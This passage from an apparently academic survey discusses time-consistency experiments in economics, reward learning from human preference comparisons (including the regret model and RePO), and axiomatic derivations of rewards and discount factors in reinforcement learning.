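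The two trials differ only after the first minute, when one ends with a dry towel and the other continues with 30 more seconds of cold water before the towel. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that the students would have refused the towel at that point. If they are right, the students would prefer the immediate towel when comparing only the continuations, but they preferred the longer trial when the same minute of pain came before both. This violates the monotonicity condition that Mitten's dialogue requires. Nobody offered the students a choice after the first minute, so their preference for the immediate towel is a conjecture, although a safe one. Scoring by peak and end also violates memorylessness, because how much a mild ending helps depends on how bad the earlier pain was.

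### Three conditions measured separately

In most experiments on changes of mind, people answered all the questions on one day. These experiments could test stationarity, but could draw conclusions about time consistency only by assuming time invariance. Halevy tested all three conditions on the same people. His three questions about $100 and $110 are a simplified version of an experiment with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. Each student completed two lists of choices between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 paid a week later. In one list the $100 was paid at once, and in the other it was paid in four weeks. Four weeks later the students chose again, without seeing their earlier answers. The smallest later amount a student accepted in each list shows how impatient they were.

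The students collected their money in classes they had to attend anyway, which kept the effort and the risk of waiting low. In the main experiment, a coin toss decided whether the early or the late answer counted for the payments in weeks four and five. A student might have matched the two answers just to avoid that gamble. So Halevy repeated the experiment over five weeks with other students. He did not tell them in advance that they would choose again, and he based their payment for the second part only on their later answers.

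| Conditions a student met | Main experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 22 |
| Only stationarity | 25 | 12 |
| Only time consistency | 15 | 3 |
| Only time invariance | 12 | 6 |
| None | 24 | 16 |
| Total | 117 | 59 |

In the main experiment, 48% of students were time consistent, or 60% if we ignore differences of a dollar. The student with the chore, who is always tempted by the present in the same way, meets only time invariance. Just 3 of the 117 students, and 5 of the 59, did the same. A one-day test would have missed the 25 who met only stationarity, because their first-day answers gave no sign that they would later change their minds. It would also have wrongly classed as time inconsistent the 15 who met only time consistency.

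Averages hide most of this. The mean amounts for immediate and delayed lists were $103.68 and $104.21, close enough to pass for stationarity, although 51 of the 117 students violated it. (Pooling can mislead in another way too: as Millner and Heal show, time invariance and time consistency go together for one person with a fixed discount factor, but not for a group whose factors differ.)

Careless answers could explain part of the table. If a student who would otherwise meet all three conditions makes a mistake on one of the three lists, their answers meet only one condition, and which one depends on the list. If mistakes were equally likely on every list, they would produce three groups of similar size. In the main experiment, the group that met only stationarity is about twice as large as either of the others, which suggests that something changed for these students between the two sessions.

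### Borrowing, doubt and real work

The amount of cash the students had may have changed. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 over every later amount in at least one of the two lists that offered it, and only 4 of them were time invariant. Halevy suggests that many of them were short of money that week. Of the other 92 students, 55% were time consistent. In *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2015) conclude from a field experiment that when people are short of cash, a violation of stationarity or of time consistency alone does not show that they overweight the present.

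People with good credit pose the opposite problem. Someone who can borrow at 20% a year should take $110 next week over $100 now, however impatient she is, because she can borrow $100 today, repay about $100.38 in a week and keep the difference. Her choice depends on the interest rate she faces, not on how she weighs this week against next. Sprenger (2015) points out that researchers have to assume such choices reflect only time preference in order to infer a discount factor from them.

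Doubts about whether promised money will arrive also affect choices. A student who half distrusts the experimenter may take $100 now over $105 next week, but prefer $105 in five weeks to $100 in four, because anyone who pays in week four will probably also pay in week five. This student violates stationarity but has no reason to change their mind later. Halevy suggests this explanation for some of the students who satisfied only time consistency.

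*Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) used work instead of money to avoid the problem of borrowing. Students divided tedious computer tasks between two weeks, deciding once in advance and again on the first day of work. They assigned about 9% more work to the earlier week when deciding in advance than when deciding on the day. In a companion study with money, the researchers found very little inconsistency. The researchers also offered students a device that made the advance decision likely to count, and 47 of 80 took it when it was free. Students who had put off more work were more likely to want it, as we would expect from Strotz's account of commitment.

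Halevy was not convinced, because the students made their advance decisions in a laboratory and their later ones online, and the two decisions had different chances of being carried out. When the researchers repeated the experiment with equal chances, he notes, the difference was significant only when the penalty for postponing work was high. Reddinger (2025) has since tested the role of chance by having workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, either two days ahead or just before starting. Present bias, the extra weight on whatever is immediate, was far greater when the decision was certain to take effect. This makes it less likely that uncertainty created the bias in effort studies, and more likely that it hid some of it. The result also bears on the independence axiom, which implies that if two allocations have the same chance of taking effect, the size of that chance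 should not change which one a worker prefers.

Larger reviews also find more present bias for other rewards than for money, but the effects are smaller and less consistent than the early studies suggested. The reviews measure present bias by a factor that multiplies the value of everything after today. A factor of 1 means no bias, and the student with the chore has a factor of ½. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 62 papers, Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang found an average of 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. Results varied a lot between studies, and selective publication had exaggerated the bias but did not account for all of it. Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer analysed 220 estimates from one type of experiment and also found that the kind of reward mattered most, though less after they corrected for selective reporting. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal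 Choice*, treat the failure of exponential discounting as settled and ask which model best explains the departures from it.

Some of these departures may come from mistaken forecasts. A worker who plans ten tasks for next week may expect a quiet week and then be busy. In another effort experiment, Matthew Gibson compared this kind of optimism with present bias by giving people information about their own past choices. The results ruled out present bias as the only cause and were consistent with optimism. Optimism would also explain why so few people pay for commitment, since someone who expects no trouble sees no need for it. If optimism is the cause, the workers' preferences may be time consistent, and the departures may come only from their wrong forecasts.

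### If the axioms are norms

The discounted sum describes people's choices poorly. Frederick and colleagues objected that it combines every motive people have for caring about time into a single discount rate. Pitis quotes their conclusion that the model "has little empirical support". He does not think this counts against his own axioms, because he offers them as requirements of rationality, which people often fail to meet.

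If a choice can be an error, as this defence assumes, it is no longer direct evidence of what a person wants, and someone has to decide which choices to correct. The axioms can't settle this, because they only show that two choices conflict. The student with the chore becomes consistent whether we discard what she thought on Monday or what she thought on Tuesday.

Strotz saw the difficulty and compared a person over time to "an infinity of individuals", each with their own interests. In practice, he would trust people to divide things between future dates as long as none of those dates is close. That favours the student's Monday view of Tuesday and Wednesday. But if Gibson is right about optimism, plans made far in advance are the most likely to rest on bad forecasts. Halevy's cash-strapped students may also have known something in week four that they could not have known in week one.

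The cold-water experiment raises the same question about the past. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) say the rule that extra pain makes an episode worse has "the force of a logical principle", and Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the longer trial a mistake. They then imagine a doctor who could add milder pain to the end of a procedure so that the patient remembers it as less bad. Few patients would agree to this in advance, yet most who had been through both versions would probably choose the longer one again. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that there is a simple answer to which preference should count. Broome's *More pain or less?* (1996) discusses this as a moral problem for doctors, while Perrett's *Preferring more pain to less* (1999) argues that the experiments create no serious ethical dilemma.

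The case for correcting people is stronger for some axioms than for others. A student who chose the longer trial has a reason to reverse that choice after learning that it contained all the pain of the shorter one, plus 30 seconds more. Someone who prefers to space out two fancy dinners has no obvious reason to change that preference. If a designer treats the discounted sum as the norm and overrules both people, the second correction replaces a preference that the person would probably stand by.

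## Training agents on comparisons of short clips, from 2017

A person can see whether a simulated robot has landed a backflip, but would struggle to write down a reward for every movement of its joints. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents for tasks like this using people's comparisons of short clips. They fitted rewards to the comparisons. The Bellman equation can use these rewards whether or not the judges' own preferences have the form it requires.

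### Fitting rewards to answers

The method collects comparisons, fits the reward model and trains the policy at the same time. People watch pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. They pick the better clip, call the two equally good, or say they can't compare them. The reward model is a neural network that predicts a reward for each step.

A logistic formula links the answers to the rewards. Let R₁ and R₂ be the partial returns of two clips, meaning the sums of the predicted rewards inside them. Then

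P(the judge prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

If the partial returns are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being preferred. A clip whose return is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose return is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Chess ratings predict game results from rating differences in a similar way. Training fits the rewards to make the judges' actual answers as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

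With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, the results were more mixed. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) still uses the formula, applying it to 350 comparisons of an off-road robot's routes, with a discount factor inside each clip.

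### What the formula assumes

Adding up rewards requires a stronger assumption than Koopmans's general aggregator. It implies that the trade-off between two steps can't depend on the other steps in the clip, so it doesn't fit the museum visitors who moved their French dinner because a lobster dinner came later. The 2017 formula also has no discount factor, so the order of good and bad moments makes no difference, though Christiano and colleagues note that adding one would also be reasonable. Discounting hardly matters over two seconds, but the agent may have to weigh rewards minutes apart, and the comparisons contain almost no information about how to do that.

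Each predicted reward depends only on what the agent observes and does at that step (in the Atari games, on the last four observations), so a clip gets the same score whatever came before it. This builds in memorylessness, an assumption that some later reward models relax by taking the whole clip as input.

The formula also keeps only the reward part of the Bellman equation and drops the value of what follows the clip. None of the axioms on preferences implies this, and judges may well consider both parts. In the racing game Enduro, they tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's real score. Christiano and colleagues describe this as useful shaping of the reward, but we would also expect it from judges who think about where a clip is heading. The clips generally start in different situations too, which makes the judges'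 answers harder to interpret.

The formula also assumes completeness. Christiano and colleagues discard every "can't compare" answer, so the fitted preferences are complete even if the judges' are not.

### Decisions and outcomes

Pitis asks whether a judge should rate the outcome or the decision, a question that arises because a finished trajectory no longer contains any uncertainty. Suppose one clip shows a driver who overtakes on a blind bend, meets nobody and arrives early, and another shows a driver who waits. A judge will prefer the first clip if rating the outcome and the second if rating the decision. Someone who sees merit in both readings may prefer each clip to the other, which no ranking allows.

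Pitis therefore applies his own axioms for rewards and discount factors to prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there, so none of the uncertainty has been resolved. It includes the starting state because that can affect which of two policies is better. He admits that it is hard to ask people about prospects, and a video of one run can't show a whole prospect.

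*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which comparing outcomes isn't enough to identify the best choice. An agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or take a gamble that gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If a win gave only 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. But a judge who compares outcomes ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing third in both cases. If she never makes a mistake, even infinitely many comparisons won't settle whether the agent should gamble.

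Her error rate shows how far apart the outcomes are, as well as their order. Under the logistic formula, she would prefer the safe clip to the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons if a win is worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. Von Neumann and Morgenstern use lotteries to get the same information. Using error rates this way works only if people's errors follow the formula closely, even when they are very rare.

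### The regret model

Knox and colleagues propose that judges rate decisions. Let V*(s) be the value of state s under the best policy, and Q*(s, a) the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a clip is

regret = sum over the steps of [ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ].

It takes the place of partial return in the logistic formula, except that lower regret is better. If every action has a certain result, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel, leaving

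regret = V*(start) − [ partial return + V*(end) ].

A judge of this kind judges the two versions of the gamble differently. If a win is worth 11, gambling has a regret of 0 whether the agent wins or loses, and playing safe has a regret of 0.5. If a win is worth 9, playing safe has a regret of 0 and gambling has a regret of 0.5.

The two models can also disagree when nothing depends on chance. Suppose an agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal, which is five steps away. The first two clips below follow an example from Knox and colleagues. In the third, the agent also picks up a coin worth 1.

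| Clip | Distance from the goal at the end | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | 3 | −2 | **0** |
| Two steps away from it | 7 | −2 | 4 |
| Two steps away, picking up a coin | 7 | **−1** | 3 |

If judges compare the clips by partial return, the first two tie, and judges prefer the third to the first 73% of the time. If they compare the clips by regret, they prefer the first to the second 98% of the time and to the third 95% of the time.

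Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by smaller amounts. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

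On a measure of prediction error, guessing scores 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. The typical probability given to people's actual answers was therefore roughly 50% for guessing, 54% for partial return and 57% for regret. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual answers well. Where there was enough data to check, people also tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, even when the difference in partial return stayed the same.

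The choice of model mattered most when there were few answers. With about 180 or more, both models always led to a near-optimal policy, but with 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had added a second batch of clips specifically to help the partial return model, without which it produced policies worse than acting at random.

The study shows that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip, but it doesn't answer Pitis's question about decisions and outcomes, because the delivery game involved no chance and a good decision always had a good result. The regret model also depends on the axioms. It uses V*, which comes from a Bellman equation, so it describes only judges whose preferences already fit such an equation and who can recognise the best action when they see it.

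Comparing whole trajectories avoids part of the problem. If two trajectories start and end in the same states, and nothing depends on chance, V*(start) and V*(end) are the same for both, so partial return and regret rank them alike. This is one reason Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, simulated comparisons of whole trajectories in tasks such as pandemic lockdowns and motorway traffic. But a single comparison covering hundreds of steps gives little indication of which steps were good.

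### Counting the future twice

Most developers fit the network as if judges compared clips by partial return, however the judges really choose. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what happens if the judges choose by regret instead. For each step, the network then learns an estimate of the advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which measures how much worse an action is than the best one, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one.

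An advantage already includes an action's effect on future rewards. In the grid, every step has a reward of −1, but a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, because it also makes the remaining route longer. An algorithm that treats these advantages as rewards adds the value of the next state again, so it counts future rewards twice.

If the advantages are exact, this leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the discount factor. The best action scores 0 in every state, so the most an agent can collect from any state is 0, and the second count adds nothing. The agent also learns faster than it would from the true reward, because the immediate score already identifies the best action.

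Fitted advantages are not exact, however, and the data cannot reveal one kind of error. If we add the same amount to the score of every step, the totals of two equally long clips rise by the same amount, and the predicted answers don't change. Suppose the fitted scores in the grid are all 1.5 too high:

| | Total with exact advantages | Total with scores 1.5 too high |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the goal | 0 | 1.5 |
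| One step away from it | −2 | −0.5 |
| Five steps to the goal, which ends the task | 0 | 7.5 |
| One step away and one step back | −2 | 1 |

With the inflated scores, the agent gains 1 each time it steps away and back. Without discounting, it will pace back and forth forever instead of finishing the task. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each state still walks to the goal, because it doesn't count the future a second time.

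Scores that are too low cause the opposite problem in tasks that should continue indefinitely. If every loop has a negative total score, an agent that treats the scores as rewards will end the task if it can. Knox and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds with simulated judges who chose by regret. In 75 of 1,080 runs, treating the scores as rewards gave a different result from taking the highest-scoring action in each state. The total score of the best available loop correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those 75 runs.

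One remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for every extra step. This gives the scores a fixed reference point and reduces the error, but doesn't remove it. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by using only tasks that could not end early, though their stated reason was that the moment when a task ends can reveal what the task is about.

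Always taking the highest score avoids the second count, but if the judges go by partial return, the scores are ordinary rewards and the agent will ignore the future completely. In the grid, every step would score −1, so the agent would have no reason to walk towards the goal. The same formula fits the answers in both cases, so a developer has to know how the judges reached their answers to use the scores correctly.

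### What judges expect of the agent

The regret model assumes that judges imagine perfect behaviour after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the best policy in the formula with the policy the judge believes the agent will follow. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff, which is better for a perfect driver, or a longer, safer road, which is better for a driver that sometimes swerves. If judges prefer the cliff road because they expect a perfect driver, but training produces an imperfect one, the car may go over the edge.

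The paper proves a limit on the damage for a simplified case in which judges answer questions about single steps without error. If a judge misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), which is ten times the judge's error when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

They also simulated the problem on a 7 × 7 grid with cliffs, using agents that sometimes act at random. The table compares a judge who assumes a perfect agent with one who knows how often the agent acts at random.

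| How often the agent acts at random | Average return if the judge assumes perfection | Average return if the judge knows the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | **3.11** | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | **−3.70** |
| 50% | −8.45 | **−7.36** |

The two clumsiest agents did better when trained by a judge with accurate beliefs, because agents trained by an optimistic judge learned to walk close to the cliffs. At 10%, though, the optimistic judge produced the better agent.

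Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs about an agent change their answers. One group watched a video of a self-driving car obeying traffic laws, another watched a video of it crashing, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crash preferred caution more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either.

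The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The researchers recruited 259 people but analysed only 46 per group, and they used only answers given with extremely high confidence. A crash video might also make people more careful about driving in general. However, people who saw it wrote more critical comments about the car's skills, which suggests their view of the agent had changed too.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing judges typical footage of the agent's current behaviour before they answer, which should make the judges' beliefs more accurate. It also means the right answer about the same two clips can change as the agent improves, so answers from early in training may become misleading later.

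### Regret in language models

Chatbot developers usually train a model to maximise the score of its current reply, without adding the value of later turns. This ignores the rest of the conversation if the score is a reward. But if people judge replies by regret, as Knox and colleagues suggest, the score is an advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply regret to the separate steps of a written solution. They argue that people judge an unfinished solution by how they expect it to continue and by what the writer could have done instead. Their definition is

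regret = V*(text so far) − Q^μ(text so far, next step)

where μ is the policy that produced the text. The first term assumes the best possible continuation, while the second assumes that the actual writer carries on. A step can therefore have high regret because its writer is likely to spoil the rest, even if a better writer could have rescued it.

Kim and colleagues turned this definition into a training method called RePO. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. RePO adds a term for how far the writer's later steps depart from those of the best policy. They tested it alongside DPO and KTO on two small Qwen3 models. KTO learns from labels on single answers and accounts for people's dislike of losses.

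| Test | Model size (parameters) | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat), win rate | 1.7 billion | 23.4% | **30.4%** | 27.1% |
| Arena-Hard (chat), win rate | 4 billion | 44.5% | **63.9%** | 60.1% |
| MATH, correct answers | 1.7 billion | 53.4% | 54.4% | **54.5%** |
| MATH, correct answers | 4 billion | 56.7% | **67.4%** | 65.5% |

RePO beat DPO on all four tests but beat KTO on only one, by a tenth of a point. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues cut the endings off correct solutions and added as many as 30,000 comparisons in which the complete version was better. These examples raised the smaller DPO model's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 72.6% to 77.7%, but left RePO's at about 80%. The result fits their claim that RePO penalises unfinished reasoning without such examples.

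None of these results shows that people judge by regret. The chat comparisons came from a synthetic dataset, and in the mathematics data the preferred solution was simply a correct one. Adding a term for the writer's later steps could improve training on such data even if human judges never considered what would happen after a clip ended.

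## Axioms that yield a reward and a discount factor, 2019–2023

Fitting a reward model to comparisons assumes that some reward fits the judge's ranking. In reinforcement learning, this assumption is called the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Between 2019 and 2023, three papers formalised the hypothesis as theorems about which rankings have such a reward. All three rely on the same short argument.

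### From a ranking to a reward and a weight

Suppose a ranking of lotteries over trajectories satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it has a utility function U. Suppose also that it is memoryless: putting the same step in front of all continuations leaves their ranking unchanged. Then every step t has a reward r(t) and a positive discount factor γ(t) such that, for every continuation L,

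U(t, then L) = r(t) + γ(t) · U(L).

The proof has four steps:

1. Fix t, and let U′(L) stand for U(t, then L). Putting t in front of a gamble over continuations gives a gamble with the same odds, so U′ is an expected utility too.
2. By memorylessness, U′ ranks all continuations, and all lotteries over them, in the same order as U.
3. Two expected utilities that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero and unit. So U′ = r + γU for some number r and some positive number γ.
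4. Give "nothing more happens" a utility of 0. Then r is the utility of t on its own.

Step 3 makes a continuation's utility with t in front a straight-line function of its utility without t, as an example shows. Suppose the worst continuation has utility 0 and the best 100. A middling one that ties with a gamble giving the best 70% of the time and the worst otherwise has utility 70. Suppose that with t in front, the worst has utility 20 and the best 100. Memorylessness preserves the tie, so the middling continuation must then have utility 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, which equals 20 + 0.8 × 70. Every other continuation falls on the same line, with r = 20 and γ = 0.8.

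Koopmans did not consider lotteries, so only the order of the continuations mattered and his aggregator could be nonlinear in their utility. Lotteries also fix the ratios between differences in utility, so the aggregator must be linear in the utility of the continuation. The discount factor can still vary from step to step, as in the food example, where eating more today reduces the weight on everything after.

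Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that if every policy has a well-defined value, some optimal policy looks only at the present state. Whatever has already happened adds a fixed amount to the utility of the future and multiplies it by a positive number. Neither changes which continuation is best, so the agent can solve

V(s) = max over a of E[ r + γ V(s′) ],

where r and γ belong to the step from s to s′.

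### What the ranking compares

The three papers apply this argument to different objects.

| | What people rank (and lotteries over it) | What r and γ depend on | Range of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | a starting state plus a policy | state and action | above 0 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | finite trajectories in a given environment | state, action and next state | above 0 |
| Bowling and colleagues | finite histories of observations and actions | observation and action | 0 to 1 |

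An agent only chooses between plans that start from its current state. The theorem also requires comparisons between plans that start from different states, so Pitis imagines the agent's designer choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which state the agent will start in. This is less far-fetched for a machine than for a person, because a designer can set an agent's internal state.

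Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider their approach simpler than Pitis's. Finite trajectories can be listed, whereas combinations of states and policies cannot, and their approach adds one axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's where Pitis needs two and an assumption. A lottery over trajectories, unlike a single trajectory, contains unresolved chance, so a judge who sees the odds of meeting another car on the blind bend can rate the driver's decision as well as its outcome.

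Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of all the histories that might occur, without reference to a particular environment. The environment then determines which histories are possible. Their account also covers preference training, where one party (the designer) holds the preferences and another (the agent) optimises. If the designer sees more than the agent, the axioms apply to what the designer sees, and the reward can depend on facts hidden from the agent.

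Their histories are finite, so they need a rule for endless tasks. Under their rule, one policy is at least as good as another if its lottery over histories of length n ranks at least as high for every n beyond some point. Like Jonsson's limit axiom, this rule leaves some pairs unranked. Without discounting, for example, it does not rank his streams 2, 0, 2, 0, ... and 1, 2, 0, 2, ... against each other. A complete ranking of lotteries over finite histories therefore doesn't guarantee a complete ranking of policies.

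### Three paths along a cliff

None of this requires the discount factor to be the same at every step, although most reinforcement learning assumes it is. Pitis illustrates the difference with an agent that walks along a cliff for ever, on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path for ever is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one path at a time but can't climb back up.

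| Plan | Utility | Value if γ is always 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 | 100 |
| Start in the middle, go down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start in the middle, stay one step, then go down | 70 | 70 |
| Middle path for ever | **0** | **−20** |
| Start high, go down as fast as possible | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, stay one step, then go down | 60 | 60 |
| High path for ever | **50** | **−30** |

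We calculate the last column by choosing rewards that match the values of the plans ending on the low path, then applying those rewards to the other two. Staying in the middle for one step turns a plan worth 80 into one worth 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Collecting −2 for ever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. On the high path, the reward must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, and collecting it for ever is worth −30. Both values are wrong, and they rank the middle path above the high path, which reverses the correct order.

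Another fixed discount factor would not help. The two rewards are 70 − 80γ and 60 − 70γ, which differ by 10(1 − γ). Over an endless walk, the discounted differences add up to 10, so the middle path is 10 ahead of the high one whatever the value of γ.

The utilities themselves are coherent. On the high path, adding a step before a continuation worth 50 gives a plan worth 50, and adding it before a continuation worth 70 gives a plan worth 60. The step halves the difference between the two values, so its discount factor is 0.5 and its reward is 25. On the middle path, continuations worth 0 and 80 become plans worth 0 and 70, so the discount factor is 0.875 and the reward is 0. Pitis concludes that rationality does not require a fixed discount factor.

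A fixed discount factor can still identify the best plan. Let U\* be the utility of acting optimally. Pitis proves that for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, exactly one reward function gives every state and every first action its correct value under optimal behaviour:

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ · E U\*(s′).

The rewards of −2 and −3 come from this formula. An agent that maximises them perfectly goes straight down to the low path, as it should.

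The fixed-γ rewards can misrank plans that fall short of the best one. Suppose a developer has two partly trained agents on the high path. One stays there forever, and the other drops to the middle path and remains there. In Pitis's full version of the example, these plans are worth 50 and −2, respectively. The fixed-γ rewards value them at −30 and −20, so a developer who relies on those rewards keeps the worse agent. Pitis shows that a policy's true shortfall from the optimum is a linear function of its shortfalls in measured value across the states, but this relationship does not preserve the order of imperfect policies. He considers the problem serious because general-purpose agents may never act optimally. It also matters for preference training, since judges often compare imperfect behaviour.

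### Discount factors above 1

The derivation requires γ to be positive but allows it to exceed 1. When γ is above 1 at a step, the choice of what follows matters more. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, mentions investments and other compounding effects.

Richard Meyer in 1976 and Larry Epstein in 1983 had derived almost the same recursion, but with a discount factor of at most 1, because they assumed that every conceivable trajectory has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. Suppose a step has a discount factor of 1.2. Its reward must be 0, because otherwise repeating it forever would have no finite utility. But then repeatedly putting the step in front of a trajectory with utility 10 gives utilities of 12, 14.4, 17.3 and so on without limit, which contradicts the assumption that utilities are bounded.

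Pitis rejects the demand that an agent evaluate every conceivable trajectory. A chess program has no need of an opinion on a game in which the same pawn makes its opening move for ever. In a variant of the cliff example, an agent that tries to stay on the high path trips half the time and lands on the middle path, from which it goes straight down for 80. Each attempt has a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 1.2. The value X of this plan satisfies

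X = 25 + 1.2 × (½X + ½ × 80),

which gives X = 182.5. An agent that never tripped would collect an infinite total, but the probability of never tripping is zero.

Endless plans do need some limit. Pitis's horizon continuity axiom requires that following a policy for n steps and then switching to another gets as close as we like, as n grows, to never switching. The far future must eventually stop mattering, even if single steps magnify it. His 2026 paper has a one-state example that breaks the axiom. A safe action has r = 10 and γ = 0.5, and a risky one has r = −25 and γ = 2. Taking the safe action for ever is worth 20, and taking the risky one first lowers this to −25 + 2 × 20 = 15. But the equation

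V = max{ 10 + 0.5V, −25 + 2V }

has a second solution, V = 25, at which the risky action looks better. An agent that relied on this solution would take the risky action for ever and lose 25, then 50, then 100.

The same paper covers agents that choose partly at random. Many algorithms add a bonus for randomness, and an agent that values its own random choices above the average of their results violates independence. Pitis therefore applies independence only to chance events in the environment and uses separate axioms for the agent's own choices. In the one-state example, the equation has no finite solution once the bonus is large enough. Horizon continuity and a technical condition together rule out such cases.

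Bowling and colleagues restrict γ to values between 0 and 1. This range covers the usual objectives in reinforcement learning, including undiscounted sums, discounted sums and episodic tasks, but it excludes the agent that trips.

### A ladder of conditions

We can now put the conditions in order of strength. Each row assumes the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

| Further condition | Form of the utility | What the reward depends on |
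|---|---|---|
| None | a utility for each whole history | everything so far |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + γ(t) · U(next), with γ(t) above 0 | the latest step |
| Temporal γ-indifference | the same, with γ(t) between 0 and 1 | the latest step |
| Temporal γ-indifference with one γ for all steps | r(t) + γ · U(next) | the latest step |
| Additivity | r(t) + U(next) | the latest step |
| Path-obliviousness | score of the final state minus score of the first | where the step starts and ends |

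Temporal γ-indifference is the axiom that Bowling and colleagues introduced. It expresses the recursion as a tie between two lotteries. Take a step t and two continuations A and B. The axiom requires a judge to be indifferent between

- "t, then A" with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise B; and
- "t, then B" with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise A.

If γ = 1, both probabilities are one half. The judge faces an even chance of A or B and doesn't care which of them t delays, even if A is far better than B. If γ is below 1, delaying the better continuation reduces value more than delaying the worse one, and the unequal probabilities offset the difference.

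Temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness when γ is positive but not when γ = 0, although Bowling and colleagues state the equivalence for both cases. After a step with γ = 0, all continuations tie, whereas memorylessness requires a better continuation to stay better. Tasks that end need such steps, because nothing matters after the last one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) corrects the definition of memorylessness by allowing a step either to preserve the ranking of continuations or to make them all tie.

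Temporal γ-indifference gives ordinary fixed discounting when γ is the same for all steps. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom in a similar way. The cliff example satisfies temporal γ-indifference but not the stricter version with a single γ.

Additivity requires that a judge can improve each part of a trajectory separately. Suppose that, on the earlier map where two routes lead to the same place and two exits lead out, the scenic route has a reward of 2 but tires the walker so much that γ is only 0.1, while the dull route has a reward of 1 and γ = 1.

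| | Worse exit (worth 5) | Better exit (worth 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenic route | 2.5 | 3 |
| Dull route | 6 | 11 |

The walker prefers the better exit after either route, so its preferences are memoryless. On its own, the scenic route is worth more than the dull one, by 2 to 1, but the scenic route with the better exit is worth less than the dull route with the worse exit. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a similar map to show that memorylessness allows such cases and additivity rules them out.

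Additive rewards can still reproduce the effect of a fixed discount factor below 1. If a task has a 10% chance of ending after each step, later rewards count for less in the same way as with γ = 0.9. A γ above 1 can't be reproduced with any chance of ending.

Path-obliviousness goes further and makes the route irrelevant. It suits chess, where only the final position counts, but not figure skating.

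In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that without the continuity axiom, utilities become lists of numbers that we compare entry by entry, as when an engineer minimises radiation first and cost second. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman extend the recursion to such lists by making the reward a list and γ a matrix in which lower priorities can never affect higher ones. No single-number reward expresses goals ranked this way, although they can have optimal policies.

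### Asking someone for a discount factor

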